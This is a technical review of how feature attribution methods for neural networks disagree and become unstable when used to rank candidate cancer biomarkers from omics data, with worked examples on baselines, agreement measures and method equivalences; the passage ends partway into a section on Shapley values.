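# Instability of feature attribution within method families, and the case for benchmarking predictor-attributor pairs

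## Predictors, attributors and ranked lists of candidate biomarkers

Feature attribution gives each input of a trained model a score for its contribution to the model's output. Biomedical researchers use it to look for biomarkers, which are measurable features, such as a gene's expression or a mutation, that indicate a disease state, a prognosis or a likely response to treatment. They train a model to predict an outcome from molecular measurements, score each measurement with an attribution method, and treat the highest-scoring ones as candidates. This only makes sense if the scores stay roughly the same under another reasonable method or after retraining, and often they do not.

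The predictor is the trained model that estimates an outcome, such as survival or drug response, from a patient's measurements. The attributor is the method that scores each feature's contribution to the predictor's output. A pair is one predictor design used with one attributor.

The measurements are usually omics data, which are levels of thousands of molecules of one kind (RNA transcripts, proteins, methylation sites on DNA) in each sample. In *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, Nativel, Dandou and colleagues (2026) review how these data are used to predict diagnosis, prognosis and treatment response, and call omics technologies a major source of biomarkers.

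### From a table of patients to a list of genes

*A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* (Zuo, Yang and Zhao, 2026) covers 6,248 patients with 15 types of cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour data. For each cancer, the input is a table of gene expression in the tumours, with one row per patient (between 287 and 918 rows) and one column per gene. The researchers kept only 2,000 genes, which together account for 80% of the variance in the data.

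Their predictor is a neural network with four hidden layers of 256 units, which outputs a patient's chance of surviving through successive time intervals. They trained 50 copies of it per cancer, each on a different subset of the patients. In the median cancer type it reached a concordance index of 0.622, which means that when one of two patients was known to have died first, the network ordered the pair correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attributor describes the predictor, so the attributions here describe a network that orders nearly four in ten such pairs wrongly.

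Next comes the scoring. For a predictor *f* and a patient *x* with *p* features, as Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, define it, an attributor returns a vector of *p* scores, *r*₁ to *r*ₚ. Ideally the scores split the prediction into parts:

f(x) = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₚ

where *r*₀ is a constant. With 500 patients and 2,000 genes that makes a million scores, and a laboratory needs one number per gene.

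The usual way to get a ranked list from attribution scores is to take their absolute values and average over patients. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, did this with SHAP, a widely used attributor. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer*, instead averaged the signed scores within each outcome class and then took absolute values. If a gene raises the predicted risk for half the patients in a class and lowers it equally for the other half, it scores high by the first method and zero by the second. Neither method shows whether high expression goes with longer or shorter survival.

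Some averaging across patients is unavoidable, because a single patient's scores don't reliably show which features are important. Attributors generally measure a feature's contribution against a baseline, a reference input such as all zeros or the average patient. Koenen and Wright point out that an important feature can score close to zero in a patient whose value for it is near the baseline. Permutation importance doesn't need this averaging step. It shuffles one gene's values across patients and records how far the predictor's accuracy falls, which gives one score per gene for the whole cohort.

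Sorting the genes by their averaged scores gives a ranking, and the first *k* genes form the top-*k* list. Zuo and colleagues chose *k* = 100 after trying values from 20 to 300. Only genes on the list go forward, even if gene 101 scores almost the same as gene 100. Zuo and colleagues then statistically tested each listed gene's own association with survival and searched four databases of cancer genes and drug targets. In a discovery programme, the next step is laboratory work. Few computational candidates ever reach the clinic, and Li and colleagues stress that they still need independent analytical and clinical validation.

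### Many features, few patients

Omics datasets have far more features than samples. The breast cancer data that Li and colleagues assembled cover 647 patients and about 101,700 features across five kinds of measurement. Their data on response to the drug cisplatin cover 60 patients and about 96,700 features. Each of their runs used three of the five kinds of measurement, which still left tens of thousands of features. Claborne and colleagues used two datasets of cell samples from influenza experiments, with 60 and 115 samples after cleaning and roughly 2,500 to 2,850 molecules as features.

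With more features than patients, a linear model can fit the training data in infinitely many ways, and a neural network has even more freedom, so the data alone do not determine which features the predictor should use. Correlation between features makes this worse. Suppose genes A and B always have the same (standardised) expression. Predictors that compute 2*A*, 2*B* and *A* + *B* give every patient the same prediction. For a linear model, Koenen and Wright take an ideal score to be proportional to the coefficient times the feature's value. Gene A therefore gets all of the credit under the first predictor, none under the second and half under the third, and checking the predictions would not reveal which of the three a researcher had trained.

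Zuo and colleagues describe gene expression as a dense co-expression network, in which genes of the same pathway rise and fall together. Li and colleagues say this correlation probably explains why attributors that delete one feature at a time did badly in their comparison. When the attributor deletes a gene, the gene's correlated partners supply nearly the same information, so the prediction hardly changes and the gene looks unimportant. The same happens when it deletes each partner.

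This problem appeared in the statistical literature on feature selection before it appeared in deep learning. In *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, Kuncheva observed that domain experts will try to work out why a chosen set of features is the informative one. If many other sets would have worked about equally well, showing experts only one may mislead them.

### Three kinds of instability

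Researchers use "stability" and "instability" for at least three different things, and a measurement of one is not evidence about the others.

Disagreement is a difference in scores between attributors applied to the same trained predictor and data. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several attributors on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them conflict.

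Such a conflict can arise without anyone making a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a predictor that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributor Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input a score of 0 and the second a score of 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both results are correct for their baselines. Changing the baseline therefore changes the attributor in practice, even if the software function keeps its name.

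Retraining instability is a change in scores when the predictor is retrained with another random seed or another split of the data, while the attributor stays fixed. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) defines stability similarly, as robustness to the sampling of the data and to the algorithm's own randomness. Experiments differ in how well they separate these two causes. Claborne and colleagues kept the data fixed when they retrained their network, so only its random starting weights and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) varied. Zuo and colleagues compared lists from different cross-validation folds, so the training patients changed as well. Their permutation scores also depend on random shuffles, so some of the variation they found for that attributor would remain even if the predictor never changed.

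Attribution scores can also be sensitive to the input, changing when one patient's measurements shift slightly while the predictor and attributor stay fixed. Sarpong and Commey express the ideal as a Lipschitz condition, under which the scores of two inputs differ by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the inputs. Raw gradients fail this condition in practice. This is a serious fault in one patient's explanation, because repeating the assay on the same tumour would never return exactly the same values. It probably matters less for a ranking of genes, because averaging over hundreds of patients smooths out much of the noise. Averaging does not protect against a new attributor or a retrained predictor, since either can shift a gene's scores in the same direction for every patient.

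### Four families with movable borders

Attributors can conveniently be sorted into four families. Gradient methods use the slope of the predictor's output with respect to each input. Propagation methods start from the output and pass credit back through the network, layer by layer, to the inputs. Shapley methods apply a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players, with the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Perturbation methods alter or remove input values and measure how the prediction or the predictor's accuracy changes.

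Several of the most popular attributors fit more than one description. DeepSHAP, for example, averages the results of DeepLIFT, a propagation method, over many baselines in order to approximate Shapley values. Zuo and colleagues class it as a propagation method, on the ground that its core calculation is DeepLIFT's and the Shapley part is supplementary. Koenen and Wright class it as a Shapley method, because they group attributors by the quantity that the scores are meant to add up to. Three groupings compare as follows (LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation, and GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines):

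| Attributor | Zuo and colleagues | Koenen and Wright | Sarpong and Commey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | reference-based | path-based |
| GradientSHAP | gradient | Shapley | Shapley |
| LRP | propagation | fixed-reference | gradient/backpropagation |
| DeepLIFT | propagation | reference-based | gradient/backpropagation |
| DeepSHAP | propagation | Shapley | Shapley |

Other authors classify the methods differently. Li and colleagues list DeepLIFT among the gradient methods, and Krishna and colleagues count SHAP as a perturbation method.

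If DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP produce different gene lists from the same predictor, they disagree within a family under Zuo and colleagues' grouping but between families under Koenen and Wright's. The reverse is true for DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. A statement such as "propagation methods agree with one another" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the grouping, and naming the two attributors is safer.

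### Measuring agreement between lists

Raw scores from different attributors are rarely on the same scale. In the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 24 of the 25 data scientists considered such scores not directly comparable. Most measures of agreement therefore use only ranks or membership in the top-*k* list.

The simplest measure of agreement is top-*k* overlap. If two lists of length *k* share *r* genes, their overlap is *r*/*k*. Intersection over union, or the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared genes by the number of distinct genes on either list, giving *r*/(2*k* − *r*). It ranks comparisons in the same order as overlap but gives lower values. For example, two lists that share half their genes have an overlap of 0.5 and an intersection over union of 0.33.

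Neither measure allows for luck. Fix one list of *k* genes and draw another *k* at random from the same *n*. The number of shared genes follows the hypergeometric distribution, whose mean is *k*²/*n*. When *k* is a large part of *n*, even random lists look alike; two sets of nine features out of ten must share at least eight. Kuncheva compared random sequences of features and found that intersection over union rose with the size of the set, although there was no real agreement to detect. Her index subtracts the expected overlap and divides by the largest excess possible:

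(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

Identical lists score 1, and random lists score 0 on average.

In the setting of Zuo and colleagues, *n* = 2,000 genes and *k* = 100, so two lists would share 100²/2,000 = 5 genes on average by chance. If they share 24, the index is (24 − 5)/(100 − 5) = 19/95 = 0.2. The standard deviation of the chance overlap is only about 2 genes, so chance is very unlikely to explain an overlap of 24. Yet 76 of the 100 candidates would change from one list to the other, so an index that is clearly above zero can still be too low for a laboratory to act on.

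The same arithmetic converts published index values into numbers of shared genes. Zuo and colleagues report a median index of about 0.02 for permutation importance, or roughly 7 shared genes out of 100, which is 2 more than expected by chance. For DeepSHAP in lower-grade glioma, a brain tumour, the median was above 0.41, or about 44 shared genes. The index can reach −1 only when *k* is exactly half of *n*, although Zuo and colleagues give its range as −1 to 1. With 100 genes out of 2,000, two lists that share no genes score −0.05.

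Two further measures take account of order. Kendall's tau is the number of gene pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1. It treats all ranks alike, which is a weakness here. Among 2,000 genes there are 1,999,000 pairs, and only 4,950 (about 0.25%) are within the top 100, so two rankings can have a high tau because they agree about genes that nobody will test. Claborne and colleagues used a weighted version that counts matches near the top more heavily.

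Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) proposed it for lists such as search results. It averages the overlap of the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on, with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step. Li and colleagues set the factor to 0.98, which puts most of the weight on about the first 50 ranks. The measure has no correction for chance, but the chance level is low with so many genes. For random rankings of 2,000 genes, it is 1/(2,000 × 0.02) = 0.025.

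| Measure (*n* = 2,000, *k* = 100) | Expected from random lists | With 24 shared genes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* overlap | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Intersection over union | about 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Kuncheva index | 0 | 0.20 |
| Kendall's tau, all genes | 0 | depends on the full order |
| Rank-biased overlap, factor 0.98 | 0.025 | depends on the order |

*An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes the Kuncheva index and the Jaccard measure as the most widely accepted for top-*k* lists. Nogueira and colleagues counted at least 15 stability measures in early 2018 and found that none had all five properties they considered essential, including correction for chance. The Kuncheva index does not have all five because it requires lists of equal length, but this is not a problem when the researcher fixes *k*. They also warned that, with so many measures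 available, researchers may choose the one that makes their method look best. A reader who has *n*, *k* and *r* can convert between overlap, intersection over union and the Kuncheva index, but if a paper reports overlap without *n*, the reader cannot calculate how much overlap to expect by chance.

All the measures in the table count only exact matches. If one list contains gene A and the other contains gene B, a closely correlated gene from the same pathway, the measures count a mismatch. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) lists one measure that gives credit for correlated features, but the benchmarks by Li and colleagues and by Zuo and colleagues did not use it. Because gene expression data are so correlated, two lists can have a low index even when they reflect the same biology through different genes, though the laboratory still has two different sets of genes to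 test.

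## Why gradient and propagation methods score the same model differently

Gradient and propagation methods can rank genes differently for the same network, often because they measure different quantities. A score can measure how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a gene's value, or how much the gene contributes compared with either a value of zero or a chosen baseline, such as the average patient.

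### Two genes and three sets of scores

A linear model with two genes is enough to show the difference. Suppose a predictor computes a patient's risk score as

f = A + 1.5 × B

where A and B are the expression levels of two genes. One patient has A = 10 and B = 3, and the population means are 9.8 and 1. The patient's risk score is therefore 14.5, and the average patient's is 11.3.

| Quantity | Gene A | Gene B | Sum | Top gene |
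|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (gradient) | 1 | 1.5 | no meaning | B |
| Contribution from zero | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 | A |
| Contribution from the mean | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | B |

All three rows are correct. One more unit of B raises the score more than one more unit of A does. A accounts for most of the 14.5 when the baseline is a patient who expresses neither gene, while B accounts for nearly all of the extra 3.2 when the baseline is the average patient. Even in a model this simple, the top gene depends on which quantity is calculated.

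B ranks first here by both sensitivity and contribution from the mean, but the two rankings can differ. For a patient with A = 13 and B = 1, the contributions from the mean are 3.2 for A and 0 for B, while the gradients are still 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a financial example. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the amount invested in X plus 10 times the amount invested in Y, so the next dollar should go into Y. But if someone invested 100,000 dollars in X and 1,000 in Y, 105,000 dollars of the final capital came from X and only 10,000 from Y.

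The units of the data also affect attributions. Suppose the standard deviations of the two genes are 0.2 and 2, and the researchers standardise both genes before training, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The equivalent model makes the same prediction for every patient, but its weights and gradient change from (1, 1.5) to (0.2, 3.0). Zero now represents the population mean, so contributions measured from zero are now measured from the mean. The same attributor with the same zero baseline therefore measures different things in predictors trained on raw and standardised expression.

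### Sensitivity: the gradient and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

rᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

To compute the slope of the output with respect to each input, the software runs the patient's measurements through the network and then backpropagates from the output to the inputs. Training also uses backpropagation, but to differentiate the error with respect to the weights. Some tools report the absolute values of the input slopes, known as a saliency map.

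Slopes in a neural network can jump between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad reduces this by adding random noise to the patient's measurements *n* times and averaging the gradients:

rᵢ = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Koenen and Wright (2023) explain in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that users mostly set σ as a fraction of the input range. Averaging over more copies makes the score more precise, while a larger σ changes its meaning by making it describe a wider neighbourhood around the patient.

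Even SmoothGrad can refer to two calculations, which average either the signed or the absolute gradients over noisy copies of an input. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the predictor. The absolute average is not the gradient of any smoothed predictor. If a gene's gradient is +1 in half the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, its score is 0 with signed gradients and 1 with absolute gradients.

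### Contribution from zero: gradient times input and LRP

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The justification is a first-order Taylor approximation. If the predictor were linear between the patient's input and an input of all zeros, these products would add up exactly to f(x) − f(0). For a curved predictor, their sum only approximates this difference, and less accurately as the patient's values move away from zero.

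Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, has the same aim but redistributes the prediction one layer at a time:

1. Run the patient through the network and set the relevance of the output unit to the prediction.
2. Divide the relevance Rⱼ of each unit *j* among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied. Unit *i*, with activation xᵢ and connection weight wᵢⱼ, receives (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zⱼ is the total input to unit *j*, including its bias (the constant that the unit adds).
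3. Add up everything that unit *i* receives from the layer above.
4. Repeat until the relevance reaches the genes.

For example, if a unit with relevance 6 and no bias gets an input of 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those two units receive relevance of 4 and 2.

This basic rule is called LRP-0. Dividing by zⱼ produces huge values when zⱼ is close to zero, so the ε-rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator, which loses a little relevance. The αβ-rule gives positive and negative contributions different weights. With α = 1 it keeps only the positive ones, so a gene that lowers the predicted risk gets no score and a search for protective markers would miss it.

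### Contribution from a chosen baseline

Integrated Gradients lets the user choose the baseline *x*′. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

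Here α is the fraction of the path covered. The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5%. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if the two do not match.

Expected gradients, also called GradientSHAP, averages this calculation over many baselines drawn from the data:

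rᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

The average E runs over randomly drawn patients *x*′ and random fractions α between 0 and 1. The scores add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction, which may differ from the prediction for the average patient. Suppose a gene's standardised expression is −1 in half of all patients and +1 in the other half, and the predictor outputs its square, so every patient's prediction is 1. With the mean as its baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the gene a score of 1 in every patient, because an expression of 0 would produce an output of 0. Expected gradients gives it 0 in every patient, because no patient's prediction differs from the average. The score of 0 is more useful for a marker that should separate patients.

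DeepLIFT also measures differences from a baseline, but needs only one backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, define it through multipliers, which are slopes over a finite distance. The network processes both the patient and the baseline, and the software records how much each unit differs between them. For a connection, the multiplier is the weight. For a unit's nonlinear function, the Rescale rule sets it to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input:

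m = (σ(z) − σ(z′)) / (z − z′)

where σ is now the nonlinear function, *z* the unit's input for the patient and *z*′ its input for the baseline. Multiplying along each path from a gene to the output, adding up the paths, and multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives the gene's score. These scores also add up to f(x) − f(x′). A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately.

| Attributor | What the score measures | Baseline |
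|---|---|---|
| Gradient | sensitivity at the patient's values | none |
| SmoothGrad | average sensitivity near the patient's values | none |
| Gradient times input | approximate contribution | zero, fixed |
| LRP-0 | approximate contribution, layer by layer | zero, fixed |
| Integrated Gradients | contribution | chosen by the user |
| DeepLIFT | contribution, with finite slopes | chosen by the user |
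| Expected gradients | contribution, averaged over baselines | many patients |

### Plateaus and thresholds

In a linear model, gradient times input, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all give the same scores if they share a zero baseline. Curvature separates them. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. A gene could act like this if extra expression stopped mattering beyond some level. For a patient with x = 2, the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline meets a slope of 1 on the first half of its path and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. That is exactly how much the output changed. SmoothGrad depends on the noise: with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below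 x = 1, where the slope is 1, so the score is about 0.16.

Thresholds cause the opposite error. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). If x is a gene's expression, then at x = 11 the output and slope are both 1, so gradient times input assigns 11 to the gene and −10 to the bias. As x rises past 10, the gene's score jumps from 0 to about 10, while the output barely changes.

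| Zero baseline where one applies | Plateau, x = 2 | Threshold, x = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 11 |
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | 0 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1 | 1 |
| Actual change in output from x = 0 | 1 | 1 |

### When different attributors are the same attributor

The rows for gradient times input and LRP-0 match because the two methods are closely related. Ancona and colleagues showed that both methods, and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, compute attributions in the same way except for one factor. For each path from a gene to the output, they multiply the weights along the path by one factor for each nonlinear function it crosses. They then add up the paths and multiply the sum by the gene's distance from the baseline. The factor is the slope σ′(z) for gradient times input, σ(z)/z for LRP-0, and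 the finite slope *m* given above for DeepLIFT.

Most of the networks discussed here use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a ReLU, both σ(z)/z and the slope are 1 when *z* is positive and 0 when it is negative. LRP-0 and gradient times input therefore give identical scores in a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs.

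DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores as them under two further conditions, a zero baseline and a network without biases. The zero input then produces zero in every hidden unit, so *m* reduces to σ(z)/z. Integrated Gradients from zero also gives the same scores in such a network. Without biases, shrinking all the patient's values by the same factor shrinks every hidden unit by that factor, so no ReLU switches on or off along the path and the gradient stays constant.

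In that special case, four attributors with different names and separate software functions return the same list. Agreement between LRP-0 and gradient times input on a ReLU network is then mathematically guaranteed, so a researcher who treats it as independent support for a biomarker counts the same evidence twice.

Several common design choices break the equivalences:

- Biases separate DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients from the other two, as in the threshold example.
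- Implementations of LRP differ in how they treat biases. In the threshold example, a rule that leaves the bias out of the denominator gives the gene 1 instead of 11. This probably explains why Sarpong and Commey state the equality with gradient times input only for networks without biases, while the proof by Ancona and colleagues, which puts the bias in the denominator, does not need that condition.
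- Other nonlinear functions can make LRP unstable. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero, so at z = 0.01 the factor σ(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful scores in networks with sigmoid or softplus units.
- Users often mix LRP rules. The study *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied the ε-rule with ε = 1 to the classification layer of its network and the αβ-rule to the convolutional layers, so its scores need not match gradient times input.
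- When a network multiplies units together, as some recurrent networks do, the Rescale formulation that Ancona and colleagues analysed no longer adds up to the change in output.

DeepLIFT's two rules, Rescale and RevealCancel, can give different attributions for the same prediction. One example is a predictor that outputs the lower of two genes' expression levels, computed as A − max(0, A − B). For a patient with A = 3 and B = 1, and a baseline of zero, Rescale assigns 0 to A and the full output of 1 to B, as do Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. RevealCancel assigns 0.5 to each gene. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) traces the difference between the two rules to how they divide the interaction between features that push a unit up and features that push it down.

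Scores from DeepLIFT can also depend on how a network computes its output. For non-negative expression levels A and B, a network that computes max(0, A − 1 − B) and one that computes max(0, max(0, A − 1) − B) always give the same output. For A = 3 and B = 1, both return 1. From a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives A and B scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because it uses only the gradients of the function. The example simplifies one by Sundararajan and colleagues, who point out that training can produce either version. DeepLIFT could therefore give a different gene list for a retrained predictor that makes identical predictions.

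### Koenen and Wright's experiments

Koenen and Wright argue that much of the reported disagreement comes from differences in what the methods measure, and that the choice of baseline is the main cause. They sort methods into four groups on this basis. Prediction-sensitive methods are the gradient and methods closely related to it. Fixed-reference methods, such as gradient times input, measure from an implicit reference point, usually zero. Reference-based methods measure from a chosen baseline, and Shapley-based methods measure from the average prediction.

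To illustrate the groups they generated data from a known formula,

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

and trained a ReLU network on 2,000 cases. X₁ is normally distributed around 0 and X₂ around 2, X₃ is uniform between −1 and 2, and X₄ is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. For X₁, X₂ and X₄ the gradient was close to 1 in every case, whatever the feature's value. Gradient times input gave X₂ contributions centred on 2. With the mean as baseline, Integrated Gradients moved the same contributions down so that they centred on 0. A case with an average X₂ therefore scores about 2 or about 0 on a feature that works in the same way throughout.

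They then tested COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that Krishna and colleagues had used to demonstrate disagreement between attributors. Their network predicted reoffending within two years with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 74.36%. When they compared how the attributors ranked each person's features, using Kendall's tau or agreement on the top two, the attributors disagreed again. When they instead correlated each feature's scores across people, all the attributors except the plain gradient methods agreed well.

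The simulations tested this correlation against known effects. Each used 12 independent features with additive effects, and the researchers repeated each setting 200 times. For every feature, they computed the correlation between its true contributions and its attribution scores over 1,000 test cases.

Most methods gave similar results when the inputs were standardised. With unscaled inputs, or inputs divided by their largest absolute value, methods with a zero baseline got worse and less stable as the effects became less linear. Reference-based methods recovered when the mean replaced zero as the baseline. The αβ-rule did poorly with nonlinear effects, sometimes no better than guessing.

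Coding categorical features as the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on hurt the zero-baseline methods in a similar way, because zero is then not a neutral value. One-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, worked well for most methods.

Effect size also mattered. Four features had a weak effect (a coefficient of 0.1), four a medium effect (0.4) and four a strong effect (1). Correlations for the reference-based and Shapley-based methods rose with effect size, and the Shapley-based methods tended to do better on weak and medium effects. Gradient times input did well on linear and partly linear effects but reached only moderate correlations on nonlinear ones. For continuous features, the plain gradient's correlations scattered around zero. A measure of sensitivity should produce this result, because the slope of a linear effect is the same in every case and so cannot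 track a contribution that varies.

These correlations depend on both the predictor and the attributor. The true contributions come from the formula that generated the data, which the network learned imperfectly. The network explained about 92% of the variance in the outcome when the effects were linear, but only 57% to 60% when they had jumps. Even a perfect attributor would have a correlation below 1 in the harder setting, because its attributions would reflect the network's errors.

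The last simulation most closely resembled biomarker discovery. Only 10 of the 20 features affected the outcome, and the attributors had to rank those 10 highest. This changed which methods did best. The plain gradient, which had failed at measuring contributions, separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when effects were linear. The Shapley-based methods did best with nonlinear effects and large samples. Single-baseline methods showed clear weaknesses in this task, although they had nearly matched the Shapley-based methods on correlation when the baseline was the mean.

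This test favoured the gradient. In the continuous simulations, all features had variances between 0.9 and 1.1, so a larger slope nearly always meant a more important feature. That would not hold on raw omics data, where some genes vary a hundred times more than others. The simulated features were also uncorrelated and did not interact, as Koenen and Wright acknowledge, whereas gene expression data contain both correlations and interactions.

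### How much of the disagreement comes from the baseline

The argument holds for cases like the two-gene model, where changing the baseline adds a constant to each gene's scores. The correlation between a gene's scores under two baselines is 1, yet the ranking of genes within a patient can flip. High correlations and conflicting rankings can therefore occur together, and neither implies that one of the attributors is faulty.

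*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework in which eight attributors, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the predictor with a simpler function. The attributors differ in the neighbourhood over which they approximate it and in how they measure the error. Two good approximations over different neighbourhoods can easily have different coefficients.

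Correlation is also unaffected by scale, which weakens the claim that baselines are the main cause. If a network has learned Koenen and Wright's formula exactly, then for a case with X₂ = 3 and X₃ = 1.5, Integrated Gradients from zero gives X₂ a score of 3 and X₃ a score of 1.5² = 2.25. Gradient times input also gives X₂ a score of 3, but it gives X₃ 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, because the slope of the square is twice the feature's value. The top feature changes from X₂ to X₃ even though both methods measure from zero. Across cases, gradient times input gives X₃ exactly double the score that Integrated Gradients does, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. The doubling is an error of the straight-line approximation, so the two methods do differ in quality here.

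The COMPAS comparison raises a similar doubt. The researchers had standardised the continuous features, so zero and the mean were the same baseline for those features. The choice between them can therefore explain rank disagreement only through the categorical features.

Clinical data also suggest that attributors differ in quality. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared attributors on three prediction tasks using hospital records, with three networks per task. An attributor scored well if the prediction fell a lot when the features it rated relevant were removed, and little when the rest were removed. Integrated Gradients beat DeepLIFT in eight of the nine combinations. DeepLIFT did worse than random scores in three, all with networks that use attention, which weights parts of the input by multiplication.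 Both methods aim to divide the prediction's change from a reference input among the features, so it is hard to explain this gap by a difference in what they measure.

Scores measured from zero differ from scores measured from the mean because their baselines differ. Other conflicts come from straight-line approximation, the handling of biases or the propagation rule, and a correlation that ignores scale cannot measure their size. A fairer test would use the same baseline for every attributor and count how many genes still change places in the top-*k* list. The size of such changes on biomedical data is a separate empirical question.

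### Choosing a baseline for a list of genes

A laboratory that wants one list must still decide what the scores should measure, even if it averages them over patients. In the two-gene model, the average contributions measured from zero are the weights times the means, 9.8 for gene A and 1.5 for gene B. If expression typically lies 0.2 units from the mean for A and 2 units for B, the average absolute contributions measured from the mean are 0.2 and 3.0, so the cohort's ranking flips, as the patient's did.

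Mathematical criteria do not settle the choice of baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues derived Integrated Gradients from axioms, such as the requirement that two networks computing the same function should get the same scores. Later authors found counterexamples to the claim that no other method satisfies these axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. These results help justify the formula for a given baseline, but not the choice of baseline.

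Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline input that contains no signal and gives a prediction near zero, such as a black image. Gene expression has no obvious equivalent. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four bases or averaged over shuffled copies of each sequence.

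For a prognostic marker, which has to distinguish patients from one another, a zero baseline on raw expression seems a poor choice because it gives high scores to genes like A that are highly expressed in everyone and hardly vary. The average patient is a better reference, but if a cohort mixes several tumour subtypes, its average profile may resemble no real tumour, and the network's output there is unreliable. Expected gradients avoids this by using real patients as baselines, although the straight path between two patients can still pass through profiles unlike any in the training data. For a diagnostic marker, healthy tissue may be the natural reference. The gradient suits a different purpose, finding the gene whose change would most alter the prediction, and its ranking depends on the units of measurement.

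## Why Shapley and perturbation methods score the same model differently

Shapley and perturbation methods remove features and record how the predictor's output changes. A trained predictor needs a number for every input, so these methods must substitute a value for each missing gene. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) shows that 26 attributors, including SHAP, LIME and permutation tests, work by removal. They differ in how they remove features, which output they track and how they turn the changes into scores.

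### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work that day. An employee's Shapley value is the average rise in profit when that employee joins, over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. With *d* players, it is

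φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

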